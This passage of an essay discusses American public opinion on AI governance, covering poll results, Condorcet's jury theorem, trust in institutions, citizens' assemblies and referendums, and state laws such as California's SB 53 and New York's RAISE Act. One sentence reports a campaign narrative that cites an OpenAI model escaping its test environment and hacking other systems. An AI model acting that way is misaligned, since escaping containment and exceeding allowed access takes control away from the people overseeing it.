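Critics can fairly say that the 82% hold their opinion lightly. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports on a September poll in which voters of both parties said the American public should decide the future of AI, not billionaires in Silicon Valley. The same 1,502 voters ranked AI last of 13 issues. (Few people would side with the billionaires when asked that way. The poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, whom the AI industry had targeted when he ran for Congress.)

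People can have a right to decide something they seldom think about. Hardly anyone has views on aircraft maintenance, but that doesn't mean airlines should be free to choose their own safety standards. Lightly held opinions are a good reason to ask people again after they have heard both sides, and to avoid drafting a law from poll results, but they are a poor reason to let AI companies decide by default.

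Majorities can also be wrong about facts. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that when people judge independently between a right and a wrong answer, enlarging the group makes the majority more reliable only if each person is more likely to be right than wrong. If each person in a group of 10,001 has a 51% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has a 49% chance, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. Voters who get their information from the same few places don't judge independently, so 82% agreement is much weaker evidence about the size of the risk than it sounds, though it is better evidence of how much risk people are willing to take.

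Some of the public's mistakes favour too little caution. People have expected AI to improve more slowly than it has, which would make them worry too little about superhuman AI arriving soon.

People who have no vote pose a harder problem. Scharpf gives the example of Germany's central bank, whose interest rates could put people out of work in France, though nobody there had authorised the bank to set them. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, and no majority of them, however large, can consent to a risk on behalf of Kenyans or people who haven't been born.

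This is a stronger objection to building than to waiting. When Americans tell their own companies to wait, they are declining to impose a danger on Kenyans, and they can end the delay later if it turns out to be a mistake. Waiting can also harm foreigners, since a Kenyan patient might die before the delay ends, or a less careful country might build the system first. Still, an American majority has a much better claim to restrain American companies than to authorise them to put the whole world at risk, which it couldn't do even if 82% of Americans supported going ahead.

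People who cite public opinion also work to shape it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a "compelling narrative" for safety rules that worked with both liberals and conservatives. The narrative begins with present problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, moves on to an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ends with future catastrophe. Companies also try to influence opinion through advertising, lobbying and forums whose questions they help to choose.

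Opinions that someone has tried to influence can still count, as they do in elections. Their weight should depend on whether people could hear the other side and whether polls with different sponsors get the same result. The general wish for human control meets the second condition, since AP-NORC, which isn't campaigning on either side, found it in eight out of ten adults. The 82% figure deserves somewhat less trust because it comes from an advocacy group's agree-or-disagree question.

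### Whom do people want in charge?

People are more certain that they want AI to be overseen than about who should oversee it. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, surveyed 2,000 American adults for the research organisation RAND in March and April 2025. On the importance of having somebody monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems, 78% gave a score of at least 6 out of 10, and 48% gave a 10. When asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems, respondents chose "none of the above" more often than any other answer.

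More than half of those who chose an institution picked a partnership, either between several countries or between government and business. This is surprising, because 72% had rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10.

The more people cared about oversight, the less they wanted to leave AI to companies. For each extra point of importance, the log-odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" rose by 0.208, and those of choosing private firms fell by 0.097. Compare someone who rates oversight at 10 with an otherwise similar person who rates it at 5. The first person's odds of choosing a multinational partnership rather than private firms are higher by a factor of

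e^(5 × (0.208 + 0.097)) ≈ 4.6.

Many people who answered "none of the above" may have meant it literally, though Sargent and colleagues read the answer as a sign that they hadn't made up their minds. According to Pew figures reported by The Next Web (2026), 67% of Americans have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% have little or none in companies to develop it responsibly. At least 26% (67 plus 59, minus 100) must therefore have little or no confidence in both. The RAND question also didn't separate operating AI from overseeing it, so someone who wants companies to run the systems and a public agency to inspect them had no accurate answer to give.

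The Center for Communication and Civic Renewal found that 57% of Americans trust scientists, compared with 10% who trust Congress and 9% who trust big corporations. That fits the Future of Life Institute's finding that people ranked international scientific organisations first among possible decision-makers.

However, many people doubt that their views are heard. Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026) found in May 2026 that 78% of adults felt they had little or no say in how companies and the government develop and regulate AI, including 49% who felt they had none. In the survey by Mackey and colleagues, only 41% agreed that scientists value hearing public views that might change their minds about the ethics of their research.

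The same survey asked 7,066 American adults about scientific issues in general, and 49% said public opinion should play an important role in guiding policy. The other 51% said it shouldn't, because the issues are too complex for the average person to understand. This only slightly weakens the case for asking the public. People can doubt that the average person understands gene editing and still want a say in how much danger others expose them to, and 51% wanted science events to give the public a say in stopping research that crosses moral boundaries. But the result is evidence against the claim that the public is demanding to run AI policy.

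### Giving opinion some force

Opinion can reach the people who build AI in several ways, which differ mainly in whether anyone has to obey the result.

| Method | Who decides | Does it bind companies? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Elected representatives | Yes | Lobbyists care more about AI than most voters do |
| Referendum | All voters | Yes, where the law provides for it | A yes-or-no question leaves out the alternatives |
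| Citizens' assembly | People chosen by lot | Only if a government adopts the proposals | Governments can ignore it |
| Consultation by companies | The company | No | The company chooses the questions and what to do with the answers |
| "Strong public buy-in" | Not specified | Only if a law adopts it | No threshold, population or procedure |

A referendum can stop a technology. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against starting up a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and it never opened. The United States has no national referendums, though about half the states let citizens put laws on the ballot. The difficulty with a referendum on AI is that whoever drafted the question could largely decide the outcome. Voters favoured a temporary ban over no regulation but rejected it when the alternative was mandatory standards.

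Assemblies can consider more than two options, but they depend on politicians to act. Before France's citizens' convention on climate began in 2019, President Macron promised to pass on its proposals "without filter", but parliament later adopted many of them in weakened form. The Living Library summarises five designs for assemblies on AI, including an independent global assembly and a citizens' review of AI summits. A global assembly would at least give people in countries such as Kenya a voice, though it would have no power over AI companies in California.

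Companies sometimes consult the public themselves. *Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 people help draft principles for an AI model. Siu thinks voluntary experiments aren't enough, even though she helps run the Stanford lab behind Meta's forums. But she wants public input "not to slow innovation", and slowing it is roughly what the 82% asked for. Consultation that rules out slowing down can improve a product without addressing whether to build it.

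The last method comes from the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Its signatories ranged from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. The two conditions roughly leave the facts to scientists and the question of acceptable risk to the public, and neither group could lift the prohibition alone.

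The requirement for strong public buy-in could block development even if scientists were satisfied. In the institute's survey that autumn, only about half of American adults would clearly accept superhuman AI even once it was proven safe and controllable, a level of support few people would call strong buy-in. Some who said "never" might change their minds if the proof arrived, but the statement doesn't specify how anyone would find out, or whether buy-in from Americans would be enough for the rest of the world.

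### Has the law followed opinion?

Large majorities often fail to get the laws they want. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), studied 1,779 policy questions that pollsters asked between 1981 and 2002. Even when about 80% of Americans favoured a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. (Critics have disputed their larger claim that ordinary citizens have almost no influence of their own, partly because rich and middle-income Americans usually agree.)

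Congress has sided with the public on AI at least once. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In an AI Policy Institute poll a year later, 70% of voters wanted states to keep some authority to regulate AI, and only 16% would bar them from doing so. State officials of both parties had lobbied hard against the freeze, so the senators may not have been responding to public opinion. But in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

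States have gone part of the way towards what voters say they want. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. An earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, much like the off switch that 86% of voters favour. SB 53 left that requirement out.

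Similarly, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which Bores sponsored, in June 2025 with a clause forbidding developers to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

The Next Web reported in 2026 that the federal government still had no coherent framework for regulating AI, despite months of deliberation and a scrapped executive order. Ortutay and Sanders reported that by September, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. Neither party therefore had much reason to act on the disapproval.

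Both state laws mostly improve what Schmidt calls throughput, by making companies disclose more about what they are doing. Neither requires a company to show that it can keep control before it builds AI smarter than humans.
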